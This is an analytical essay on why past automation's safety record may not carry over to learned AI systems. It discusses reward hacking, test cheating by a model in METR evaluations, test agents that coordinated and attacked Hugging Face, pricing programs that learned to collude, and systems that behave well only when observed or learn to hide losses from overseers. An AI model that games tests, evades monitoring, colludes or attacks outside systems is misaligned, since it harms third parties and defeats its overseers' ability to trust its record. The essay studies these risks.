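When a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two overlapping kinds. In one, the score is a poor measure of what the designers want. In the other, the score is reasonable, but the environment has a bug or a missing rule that lets the system avoid the task.

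There are many examples from narrow systems. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes, drawn from 90 submissions, about evolutionary searches that surprised the researchers running them. In one, a search meant to repair a faulty sorting program produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another, a candidate program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave full marks to every candidate. A search for better lenses found a design that met the formal specification but included a lens more than 20 metres thick.

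One anecdote concerns a controller that the software engineer Robert Feldt was evolving in 1997 to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied such an enormous force that the number became too large for the simulator to store and sometimes rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a very gentle landing. The Ariane 5 rocket was also lost because a number was too large for its software, but it met that fault only because it happened to fly faster than its predecessor. Feldt's search moved towards the fault because the fault scored well. The reliability calculations for old systems assume that dangerous inputs turn up at some fixed rate, which is a poor assumption for a system whose training rewards it for finding them.

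Lehman and colleagues explain that the programmers didn't foresee such results because the only way to find out what many programs will do is to run them, so you can't tell what a search will find by reading its code.

The same freedom produces the successes. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new first-hand accounts. One is about move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which went against what Go players learn as children and helped win the game. Another is about Libratus, the program that beat top poker professionals in 2017. People usually bet between a quarter of the pot and one and a half times the pot. Libratus sometimes bet thousands of dollars on a pot of one or two hundred, a tactic experts had mostly ignored because they saw it as a habit of bad players.

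Diplodocus, a program that Meta built to play a version of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation, once abandoned its entire home territory and finished in a very strong position. Dharna and colleagues suggest that human experts keep a wide safety margin to get consistent results, while agents trained to maximize average reward learn to give up that margin for a higher score. If human-designed trading programs owe part of their good record to such margins, that part of the record may not apply to learned agents.

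None of these collections can show how often reward hacking happens. Lehman and colleagues call theirs a "greatest hits" collection, and it leaves out the searches that went as planned. The hacks did almost no damage, mostly because they happened in games and simulators, and researchers could usually fix the problem once they noticed it. The anecdotes do show that a narrow goal doesn't limit a search to the expected methods, even when the search is very simple.

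### Better agents and worse results

The calculation predicts that a stronger search can do harm where a weaker one using the same score did none. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested something close to this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built four narrow simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed scores for these simulations, each slightly different from a "true" reward representing what the designers wanted. They then trained agents on the flawed scores, using neural networks that differed in size by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, and measured the true reward.

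In the clearest example, the agent controlled cars that were joining a highway. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the agent was scored on average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars with little disruption, but agents with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Highway traffic no longer had to slow down for merging cars, so average speed went up, but average journey time also went up because the stopped cars never completed their journeys.

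For five of the nine flawed scores, true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell abruptly. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller agents would have missed these abrupt drops. In most cases the flawed score and the true reward were positively correlated, so a score can be a decent guide on average and still fail when an agent optimizes it strongly.

The formal definition of reward hacking helps to explain the threshold. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it from earlier work by Joar Skalse and colleagues. A flawed score is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the score and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city can choose between these traffic policies:

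| Policy | Average speed (the score) | Average journey (the true goal) |
|---|---|---|
| Merge clumsily | 50 mph | 30 minutes |
| Merge smoothly | 55 mph | 25 minutes |
| Block the slip road | 60 mph | 45 minutes |

An agent that can only find the first two policies makes journeys shorter whenever it raises the average speed. Once it can find the third, the same score leads it to the worst of the three. Testing the weaker agent for longer would have given no warning.

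The experiment is less alarming than its headline numbers suggest, however, because two of the five failures are debatable. In the COVID simulation, the larger agent imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counted as a failure because the true reward included a penalty for the political unpopularity of restricting people before they could see many infections. In the diabetes simulation, the larger agent reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin than a poorer patient might want to pay for. Some people would choose each of these policies. The other three failures are clearer, but they all come from one traffic simulator.

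Later research has found thresholds in some settings and the opposite trend in others. Most of it studies language models, which are general systems. In the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), reward hacking appeared only in models above a certain scale. But in *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with some tests the agents could see and others they couldn't. Nearly all agents passed nearly all the visible tests, and the stronger models passed more of the hidden ones.

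*SpecBench* also describes an automated search that discarded a real C compiler (a program that translates code written in the language C) in favor of a lookup table. The compiler passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The 2,900-line table, which contained the answers to the visible tests, passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. The search selected the table because it counted only the visible tests. Searching for longer did not reliably close the gap between the two scores, and the worst cases often became worse. But Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agents made ordinary programming errors, building parts that worked separately but failed together.

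These findings fit together if a better agent is better at both the honest solution and the exploit, and its choice depends on which one gets more reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) supports this with an experiment on two small language models. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training step, both models turned to hacking sooner. When they made the tasks easier instead, one of the two stopped returning to hacking. So greater capability leads to harm mainly when the harmful plan scores higher than every honest one the agent can find. The large numbers in the calculation depend on the same assumption.

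### Two cases from general systems

The most striking recent cases involve AI models that can write, plan and program. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to find the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

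METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such runs:

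| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement, and adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. This complicates replacing the old safety record with tests of the new system, because the tests are also a score, and a strong enough search can find ways to pass them that reveal little about how the system will do the real job.

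In July 2026, about 700 of the agents OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them had found a way to exchange messages. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so no honest plan could have scored well.

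The investigators had more material than they could read and relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable, so some details may change. But if their main finding is right, agents attacked an outside company to achieve a goal as limited as passing a test.

Both cases show open-ended search, but they involve general systems, so they are not part of the record of narrow systems. A narrow trading agent could not have planned the attack on Hugging Face, because it would have no information about software or companies. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of general systems that does not consider these two cases, rates the two studies of reward hacking it covers as only a weak positive signal.

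### Ineffective or dangerous

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI is a normal technology, accept that some designs are prone to reward hacking, especially reinforcement learning on a single objective over a long period. They mention an agent in a boat-racing game that circled endlessly to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. But they think such agents will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended, real-world settings.

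Much of the evidence above supports them. A boat that never finishes, a sorting program that returns nothing and a compiler that can't compile new programs are useless, and a customer would soon notice. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that steals paperclips because it has to fetch them as quickly as possible. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. This argument about gradual adoption applies to far more than reward hacking.

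They also point out that learning is much slower outside a simulator. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned games in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken over two decades of similar practice and improvement, because mistakes on a real road can kill people. For the calculation, this means that an agent that has to learn in the real world can't try a million plans. The reply is strong where no good simulator exists, but weaker for trading and for attacks on software, where an agent can practise many times on recorded prices or copies of programs.

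The reply has a larger gap, which is that an exploit makes an agent ineffective only if it works against the agent's owner. The sorting program failed the person who wanted a sorted list, but a trading agent that learned spoofing would make real money for its fund. Other traders would bear the losses, and the fund might see only good results. When an agent's score matches what its owner wants but leaves out what other people need, the agent can be both effective and harmful, and its owner won't remove it out of dissatisfaction.

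An agent can also be ineffective and harmful at once. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get around a check they expected the scorer to make. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched that check on, and the agents could have got full marks without the attack. The attack therefore gained them nothing, but it still targeted a real company. This case only partly tests Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, because the agents were general models, not systems trained from the start on one long-term objective. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right about how often such systems will fail.

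### A short list of actions

AlphaGo searched a space of plans too large for anyone to list, but no amount of searching could have made it dangerous, because on each turn it could only place a stone on one of at most 361 points or pass. Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million chess positions a second, was safe for the same reason. The history of automation therefore includes powerful open-ended searches with a perfect safety record, but those searches only chose moves in board games, so the share of harmful plans in the calculation was zero.

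A short list of permitted actions does not solve the problem. The COVID agent of Pan and colleagues had a shorter list than AlphaGo. Each day it could raise the level of restrictions, lower it or leave it alone. Over 200 days, those three choices make about 10⁹⁵ possible sequences, though many of them have the same effect. Larger agents still found a sequence that sharply lowered the true reward. AlphaGo was safe because its moves affected only the board, but the COVID agent's choices would have affected a city if they had been real.

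Even a program that only plays a board game can affect things outside the game. In 1997, students at the University of Texas wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved program won many games by making a move extremely far away, which a board with edges would have prevented. The opposing programs ran out of memory trying to enlarge their representation of the board to include the move, and crashed.

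Restricting an agent's actions helps somewhat, even when it can't remove the problem. In the traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues rounded the agent's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the flawed score stayed about the same but the true reward fell, so the agent did less harm with coarser control.

How well this works for a useful system depends on where its actions take effect. Dharna and colleagues mention learned systems that have optimized data centres, controlled the plasma in fusion reactors and helped design computer chips. These are comparatively easy to restrict:

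| System | What it can do | How far limits on its actions can contain the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Go program | Place a stone or pass | Completely |
| Chip-design program | Produce a layout | Mostly, if engineers test the layout before making the chip |
| Plasma controller | Adjust the reactor's magnets | Mostly, if separate equipment can shut the reactor down |
| Insulin pump | Choose a dose | Partly; a cap prevents huge overdoses, but too little insulin is also dangerous |
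| Trading agent | Place and cancel orders | Partly; a cap limits its own positions, but not how other traders react |
| Network-security agent | Run commands on computers | Poorly, because almost any harmful action is a sequence of permitted commands |

For the first three, engineers can work out the worst result without knowing which plan the search will find. Narayanan and Kapoor have such cases in mind when they say people are good at building tightly scoped tools for jobs that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor. A defender of premise 3 can reasonably claim that open-ended search does not make these systems different from older automation, because the limits that contain them work whatever plan the search finds.

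The last two act through other people's decisions or computers, where the same action can be harmless at one time and disastrous at another. Some of their plans may also work by influencing the people in charge of these systems, which a list of permitted orders or commands would not show.

A fund that caps its trading agent's orders could also restrict the agent to strategies that human traders have already used. The fund could then learn a good deal about the agent from the record of past trading, but it would lose most of its reason for training one.

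## Adaptivity and speed: systems that change after testing and act before people can

A fund that freezes its trading agent after training can test the agent it will use. If the agent keeps learning, the one the fund runs on Monday will differ slightly from the one it tested on Friday. By the end of the year, the agent may behave nothing like the one the fund tested. A record describes the system that produced it, so each update makes the record weaker evidence about the system now in use.

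How much the link weakens depends on how the system changes:

- **Learning in deployment.** The system adjusts its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine its behaviour, in response to what happens in use. Nobody tests each new state before the system acts on it.
- **Retraining between versions.** Engineers train a new version separately, test it and then replace the old one.
- **Adjusting within a task.** The weights stay fixed, but the system takes recent events into account. A frozen agent that reads the past hour's prices will trade differently on a day of panic, and a test covers that behaviour only if it included such a day.

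Past automation mostly changed when people rewrote it, as Knight Capital's staff did with their order router. Engineers therefore have long experience replacing one version with another, but very little with systems that rewrite themselves while running.

Small updates can add up to a large risk. If each nightly update had a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a dangerous fault (an invented figure), a system would have a 31% chance of acquiring at least one in a year. A fund could catch many of these faults by testing its trading agent every night, but if the agent updates after every trade, there is no time to test each version.

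### Programs that learned to charge more

The best-known evidence about learning programs in a market comes from simulations. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two programs set the prices of competing products, period after period, with 15 prices to choose from. Each program used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how profitable each price is in each situation. A situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table had 225 rows and 15 columns. After every period, the program updated one cell:

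new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + δ × highest value in the new situation's row)

Here α sets how much the latest experience counts, and δ sets how much future profit counts. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. The programs at first chose prices at random, then increasingly chose the price with the highest value in the table.

Nobody instructed the programs to cooperate, and they had no way to communicate except through their prices. The researchers measured the outcome like this:

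profit gain = (profit earned − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0% when the firms compete fully and 100% when they together earn as much as a monopolist would. It ended up between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings. In the main experiment, it averaged 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four. Each program made money for its owner, as intended, but customers would have paid higher prices.

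When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from separate runs and let them keep learning, the profit gain dropped to about 20%. It then rose quickly, and the programs settled at a somewhat lower gain than before, in less than a tenth of the time they had originally needed.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) re-matched programs in the same way but switched learning off. The 1,024 pairs they trained reached prices 67% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With new partners, the frozen programs' prices were only 13% of the way.

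A competition authority could test frozen copies of two firms' pricing programs against each other and correctly find that they set nearly competitive prices. If the firms then ran the same programs with learning switched on, customers might soon pay much more.

### What keeps the prices high

Calvano and colleagues believed that the programs had learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back to the old level. Undercutting a rival is unprofitable if it sets off a price war. In line with this, the profit gain fell to 16% when the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, which gave future profit much less weight in the programs' decisions.

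Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the price war but doubt that it is a punishment. In 960 of their 1,024 pairs, the rival also cut its price after a forced price *increase*, which a firm in a cartel should welcome. In about nine pairs out of ten, prices returned to the same place from any starting point, so the return after a price cut reveals little about its purpose. (Calvano and colleagues had seen the same in 92% of their sessions.)

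They also calculated each program's best possible response to its frozen partner, and found that it would have raised profits by 17.5% on average. Calvano and colleagues, who measured this differently, estimated the loss from not responding optimally at only about 0.2%. If the newer figure is right, prices stayed high because neither program happened to try a more profitable move.

Customers pay the same price whichever explanation is correct, but the forecasts differ. If prices are high because the programs missed an opportunity, a more capable learner might find it and start competing. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites research in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude. Results for more powerful learners are mixed. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) covers one study in which neural-network programs learned to collude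 faster than ordinary Q-learners, and another in which neural-network programs did not collude.

Learned strategies may not be necessary for prices to end up above the competitive level. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that much simpler programs, which estimate demand and then pick the most profitable price, can have the same result. This favours continuity with past automation, because firms have used software of that general kind for decades.

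There is little evidence from real markets that pricing software learns to collude. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* points out that nobody has shown that Q-learning is widely used in commercial pricing. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites a study of German petrol stations that found evidence of collusion after pricing software became widely available in 2017. But firms seldom disclose how their software works, so it is hard to tell whether it learned to raise prices or somebody programmed it to.

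### Learning traders

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) moved the experiment to a financial market. In each period, two Q-learning programs receive an asset's true value and choose how much of it to buy or sell. Other investors trade at random, which partly hides the programs' orders, and a market maker sets the price based on total orders. A program that trades heavily on this information moves the price against itself and its rival, so both earn more if both trade less.

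In a market with little random trading, the programs' profits were about 75% of the way from competitive levels to those of a perfect cartel, or about 10% higher than without collusion. After a price move large enough to suggest that someone had traded heavily, both programs traded heavily for a period or two and then held back again. This response required the previous price as an input, and when the researchers removed it, the extra profit disappeared.

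That result matters for frozen systems because a program with fixed weights can still react to what its rival has just done, as long as it stores even one past price.

In a market with a lot of random trading, the programs held back for a different reason. If a program traded heavily and had bad luck, it lost a lot of money and gave heavy trading a low value. It then hardly ever tried heavy trading again, so the low value never got corrected. If it had good luck, it kept trading heavily until the value fell to a realistic level. Only bad luck had a lasting effect, which made both programs too cautious to compete. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and the owners would have no reason to fix it because it made them money.

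In both cases, trading became harder for everyone else and prices reflected the asset's value less accurately. Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, and these programs had none. This is a reasonable complaint about the word, but it doesn't affect the measured profits.

A more serious limitation is that the programs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle down. Dou and colleagues call training in a live market impractical and say that hedge funds often train in simulated markets instead. A fund that does this and then freezes its agent retrains it only between versions and can test each one. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) mentions a study in which collusion broke down when researchers moved trained programs from the training environment to the market.

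Financial authorities have begun to respond to trading systems that learn. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned of a hypothetical risk that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The SEC has allowed the Nasdaq exchange to offer an order type that uses reinforcement learning to choose how many milliseconds an order waits before it can trade. This narrow task leaves the software little room to do anything unexpected.

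### Opponents that learn

Even if a system is frozen after testing, the people and programs it deals with can still adapt. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, had an excellent record, having beaten another program that won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

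The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups. KataGo doesn't detect the danger to the ring until the attacker is about to capture all of it. The same trick worked on other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never played, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. For one, they trained an attacker and then trained KataGo to beat it, repeating this for nine rounds. For the other, they built a Go program on a different type of neural network, and ring attacks beat that program too.

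| KataGo's defence | Attacker | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | Over 97% |
| None, but searching 10 million positions per move | Original ring attack | 72% |
| Training on examples of the attack | Original ring attack | 0% |
| Training on examples of the attack | Retrained ring attack | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring attack | 81% |
| Official version of May 2024, searching 65,536 positions per move | New ring attack | 56% |

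The defences worked against the attacks KataGo had trained on. After the nine rounds, it beat all the earlier attackers, so a tester who used only those would have thought the problem was solved. But training a new attacker took less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program. The retrained attacker in the fourth row took 8% of the computing power used for the defence.

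Older automation also had adaptive opponents, but it was easier to repair. Microsoft's patch worked against the Slammer worm because engineers could find the faulty code and change it. Nobody can find a line of code that makes the Go program KataGo misjudge rings of stones, and retraining it on some rings left it vulnerable to others that look much the same to a human player.

The Go results are limited evidence about other systems. The attackers could run KataGo's network as often as they liked, whereas a fund would keep its agent private, and anyone probing it in the market would pay for each attempt. KataGo was also harder to beat when it searched more. And a fund whose agent falls for a trick loses money, which is much less serious than a catastrophe. But Go should have been an easy case for defenders, since an attacker can only place stones or pass, and KataGo had trained entirely by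 playing against an opponent. A good record against ordinary opponents is therefore weak evidence of how a learned system will perform once someone has a reason to attack it.

### Frozen models and planned changes

Aviation regulators have mostly avoided adaptive systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. European guidance from the same year covers only models that engineers train before the aircraft flies. Keeping the model fixed fits how regulators certify other flight software, because engineers can test the exact version that will fly.

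Medical software has more reason to change, since hospitals buy new scanners and see new kinds of patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains that a manufacturer can get certain changes authorised in its original application and then make them without applying again. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, check and introduce them, and assess their impact.

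Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in scans. Its update plan might let the company retrain the software on images from new scanners, provided that each version finds at least as many tumours as the previous one in a fixed set of test images. If a version fails, the company keeps the previous one. The plan specifies in advance what bridging evidence each update needs, so the record of earlier versions still provides some evidence about later ones.

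A fund could write a similar plan for its trading agent, but choosing the test would be harder. A fixed set of tumour images remains useful for years because tumours don't adapt to the software, whereas the fund's competitors do change. As KataGo's defenders found, an agent can pass every test based on old opponents and lose to the next one. The fund would need to train new attackers against each version, which is slow and expensive. A plan also covers only changes that the manufacturer can describe beforehand, which excludes an agent that is valuable because it finds strategies nobody thought of.

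### Speed without learning

The record of past automation already includes systems that acted faster than people could respond, such as high-frequency trading programs and the Slammer worm. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012; journal version 2013), Neil Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 extreme price movements in US shares between 2006 and 2011. In each, the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within a second and a half.

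These events averaged more than a dozen per trading day, and many lasted less than a second. Johnson and colleagues argue that at this timescale, the market had abruptly changed from a mixture of people and machines to machines alone. Nobody could have stopped one of these movements while it was happening.

These events give defenders of premise 3 better numbers than most of the historical argument does. Fast systems produced thousands of sudden failures that no person could interrupt, and none became a catastrophe. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared such price movements across several years and found that liquidity, meaning how easily traders can buy or sell without moving the price, was the main factor in producing them. If so, a shortage of buyers or sellers does more than speed to explain why prices jumped, although speed explains why nobody could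 step in.

The count is also limited because it covers movements in individual shares, most of them small, and the programs behind them mostly followed rules that people had written.

### Fast learners

A fast program with a fixed rule can repeat one mistake thousands of times before anyone stops it, while a fast learner can try thousands of different actions in the same time. Suppose again that one in 100,000 possible actions is harmful, and that a person needs ten seconds to shut a system down. Suppose also that the fixed program repeats a single action, while the learner picks a new one at random each time.

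| System | Actions in ten seconds | Chance of any harm | Average number of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, 1 action per second | 10 | 0.001% | 0.0001 |
| Fixed rule, 1,000 per second | 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| Learner, 1 action per second | 10 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| Learner, 1,000 per second | 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |

Speed increases the average number of harmful actions equally for the fixed rule and the learner. It also makes the learner almost a thousand times more likely to do any harm, but it doesn't change that likelihood for the fixed rule. The fixed rule is nearly always harmless, and in the rare cases when it isn't, all 10,000 of its actions are harmful.

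Whether a fast learner is more dangerous than a fast fixed rule depends on the kind of harm. The two are equally dangerous when damage builds up over many actions, as it did when Knight Capital lost money through millions of unwanted trades. When a single action is enough, such as deleting the only copy of a database, the fast learner is about 9,500 times more likely to cause the damage. A fixed rule is also much easier to test, because one trial shows what it will do in that situation. A learner that happens to be rewarded for a harmful action will repeat it.

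Real learning systems don't choose at random every time. One that chose only 1% of its actions at random would make 100 random choices in the ten seconds, and its chance of doing harm would be about 0.1%. The programs in the pricing experiments gradually stopped choosing at random altogether, and an operator can require a system to stop before it goes live.

Speed also affects how long learning takes. The programs of Calvano and colleagues needed about 850,000 periods to settle down at typical settings. That is eight years if prices change every five minutes, long enough that somebody would probably notice, but only 14 minutes if they change a thousand times per second. At that speed, programs with a new partner, which need only tens of thousands of periods, could start coordinating again in under a minute. Calvano and colleagues caution that their model doesn't apply to financial markets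 as it stands, and the slowest programs in the trading simulation would need about a year and a half even at a thousand periods per second. But a supervisor who checks a system once a day can't assume that it will learn slowly enough for daily checks to be sufficient.

### Limits that act at the same speed

Software can step in when people are too slow. A broker's software can check the size of every order before sending it, however fast the orders come. US exchanges now block trades outside a moving price band, which for the largest shares is usually 5% either side of the recent average. They also pause trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. In the example above, a check that caught 99% of harmful actions would cut the fast learner's chance of doing harm from 9.5% to 0.1%, and a check that caught all of them would cut it to zero at any speed.

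This is a strong reply, and it applies to systems that learn as much as to old programs, since the check doesn't depend on how a system chose its action. But automatic limits also have drawbacks. On 24 August 2015, the price bands triggered more than a thousand pauses, which made it harder for traders to correct prices that had fallen too far.

The main weakness of such limits is that they respond only to what they measure. In the simulation by Dou and colleagues, two programs each traded a little less than they would have under competition. No order was too large and no price crashed, so neither a position limit nor a price band would have stopped them. But the damage was modest and would have built up gradually, which gives people time to find it by studying profits and prices. Much of the fast damage in markets shows up in prices and volumes, where automatic limits can catch it.

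The remaining harms are both fast and hard to measure. A network-security agent could lock the staff of a large company out of thousands of computers within a minute, using the same commands it needs for its ordinary work. Limiting the number of commands would help, but it would also slow the agent during a real attack, when speed matters most.

Speed alone therefore doesn't separate superhuman narrow systems from past automation. But it does make the safety record of past automation weaker evidence about a system that can also try new actions or learn while it runs, and that has no automatic limit based on the harm it could do.

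An operator can often run a fast system without letting it learn while in use. A fund could let its agent trade in milliseconds with fixed weights, and update it only at weekends after testing. During the week, the agent would be as fast as the old trading programs and no more able to learn from experience. But a competitor that discovered a weakness in the agent on Monday morning could exploit it until Friday unless the fund switched the agent off.

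## Strategic competence: when a system can anticipate its overseers

A fund can freeze its trading agent, cap its orders and test it for months, but the test results are a reliable guide only if the agent behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. For an autopilot, that assumption is safe enough to go unstated, but it becomes doubtful once a system can predict what its operators will do.

### Strategy inside a task and strategy about it

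A card counter at a blackjack table tracks the cards already dealt to know when to raise her bets. Because casinos throw out card counters, she also makes a few bad bets on purpose, so that the staff take her for an ordinary gambler. Those bets are part of a strategy for being allowed to keep playing, which is separate from her strategy for winning at blackjack.

Narrow programs have been good at strategy inside a task for years. Libratus beat top poker professionals, partly by bluffing. DeepMind's DeepNash plays Stratego, a board game in which players hide the ranks of their pieces, and it bluffs by chasing a strong piece with a weak one. Meta's Cicero plays the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate, and it writes messages to win human players over to its plans. But these programs only deal with the other players. A poker program has no information about the engineers running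 it, and such information wouldn't help it win more chips.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two abilities that help explain the difference. A system with "agentic planning" uses a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives. AlphaGo qualifies, as does MuZero, a later program that learns its own model of each game. A planner also has "strategic awareness" if its model is broad and accurate enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the world around it. AlphaGo's model contains only a board and stones, so it can't represent the person who might unplug the computer. Carlsmith adds that strategic awareness comes in degrees.

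*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also lists situational awareness, a system's ability to know that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. A system could know this without having any idea how to gain power.

A system's record can depend on whether it is being observed, even if the system has no situational awareness. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test from signals such as speed and the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full emissions controls during the test and cut them back on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. They had passed official tests for years and would have kept passing them. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving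 them on the road.

Past automation already includes systems that behaved well only under observation, such as Volkswagen's emissions software, but in that case people decided to cheat and wrote the code to do it. A learned optimizer could learn to do the same without anyone deciding on it, if it has some clue about when people are watching and scores better by behaving differently when they aren't.

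### Which narrow systems need it

A trading agent has to predict other traders, which it can do from prices and orders. Predicting its own fund's risk managers helps it only if the managers affect its score, but they easily can. Suppose the managers switch the agent off for the day whenever its losses reach $5 million, and the engineers train it on simulations that include these shutdowns. The agent could score better by moving its losses into assets that rarely trade, where they take weeks to show up. It would then have learned to avoid its overseers, although it would represent them only as a pattern in the data. The fund could prevent this particular problem by leaving the shutdowns out of training.

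Skill at negotiation is harder to separate from the ability to anticipate overseers. A program that haggles over a single price can follow a schedule of offers, but one that negotiates a whole supply contract by email has to work out what the other side wants and will believe. The same skill works on the agent's own client, who reads its summary and decides whether to sign. If engineers train the agent on clients' ratings, it can improve its score by getting better deals or by describing mediocre ones more attractively.

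Cyber operations come closest to requiring a system to anticipate its overseers. Companies pay people to attack their networks to find weak points, and an AI agent could do this job. A good attacker avoids being noticed, so training would reward the agent for predicting what security staff look at. If its operators supervise it using the same kinds of logs, it will already have practised staying out of them. A defensive agent that only installs patches does not need to learn to avoid detection.

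None of these jobs strictly requires a system to predict its own operators. The fund can design a trading agent that has no information about its operators. But negotiating and attacking networks both involve predicting people, and nothing limits that ability to the people the operators want the system to predict.

### What a clean record is worth

Open-ended search, adaptivity and speed all weaken the evidence from a safety record, but engineers can usually make up for some of this by observing more, such as by examining more plans or testing again after each update. However, if a system behaves well because it expects to be observed, more observation only adds evidence about how it behaves when observed.

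Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. Say that a system has a bad disposition if it would do serious harm when it expected nobody to stop it. An assessor starts with a 10% probability that a system has a bad disposition (an invented figure). A good system always produces a clean record, and a bad one does so with probability *q*. After a clean record, the probability that the system is bad is:

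0.1*q* / (0.1*q* + 0.9)

| Chance that a bad system stays clean (*q*) | Probability that the system is bad, after a clean record |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 9.9% |

The record is equally clean in every row. It lowers the assessor's estimate of the risk by a factor of about ninety if a bad system would almost certainly have slipped up, but barely changes the estimate if a bad system would almost certainly have behaved well.

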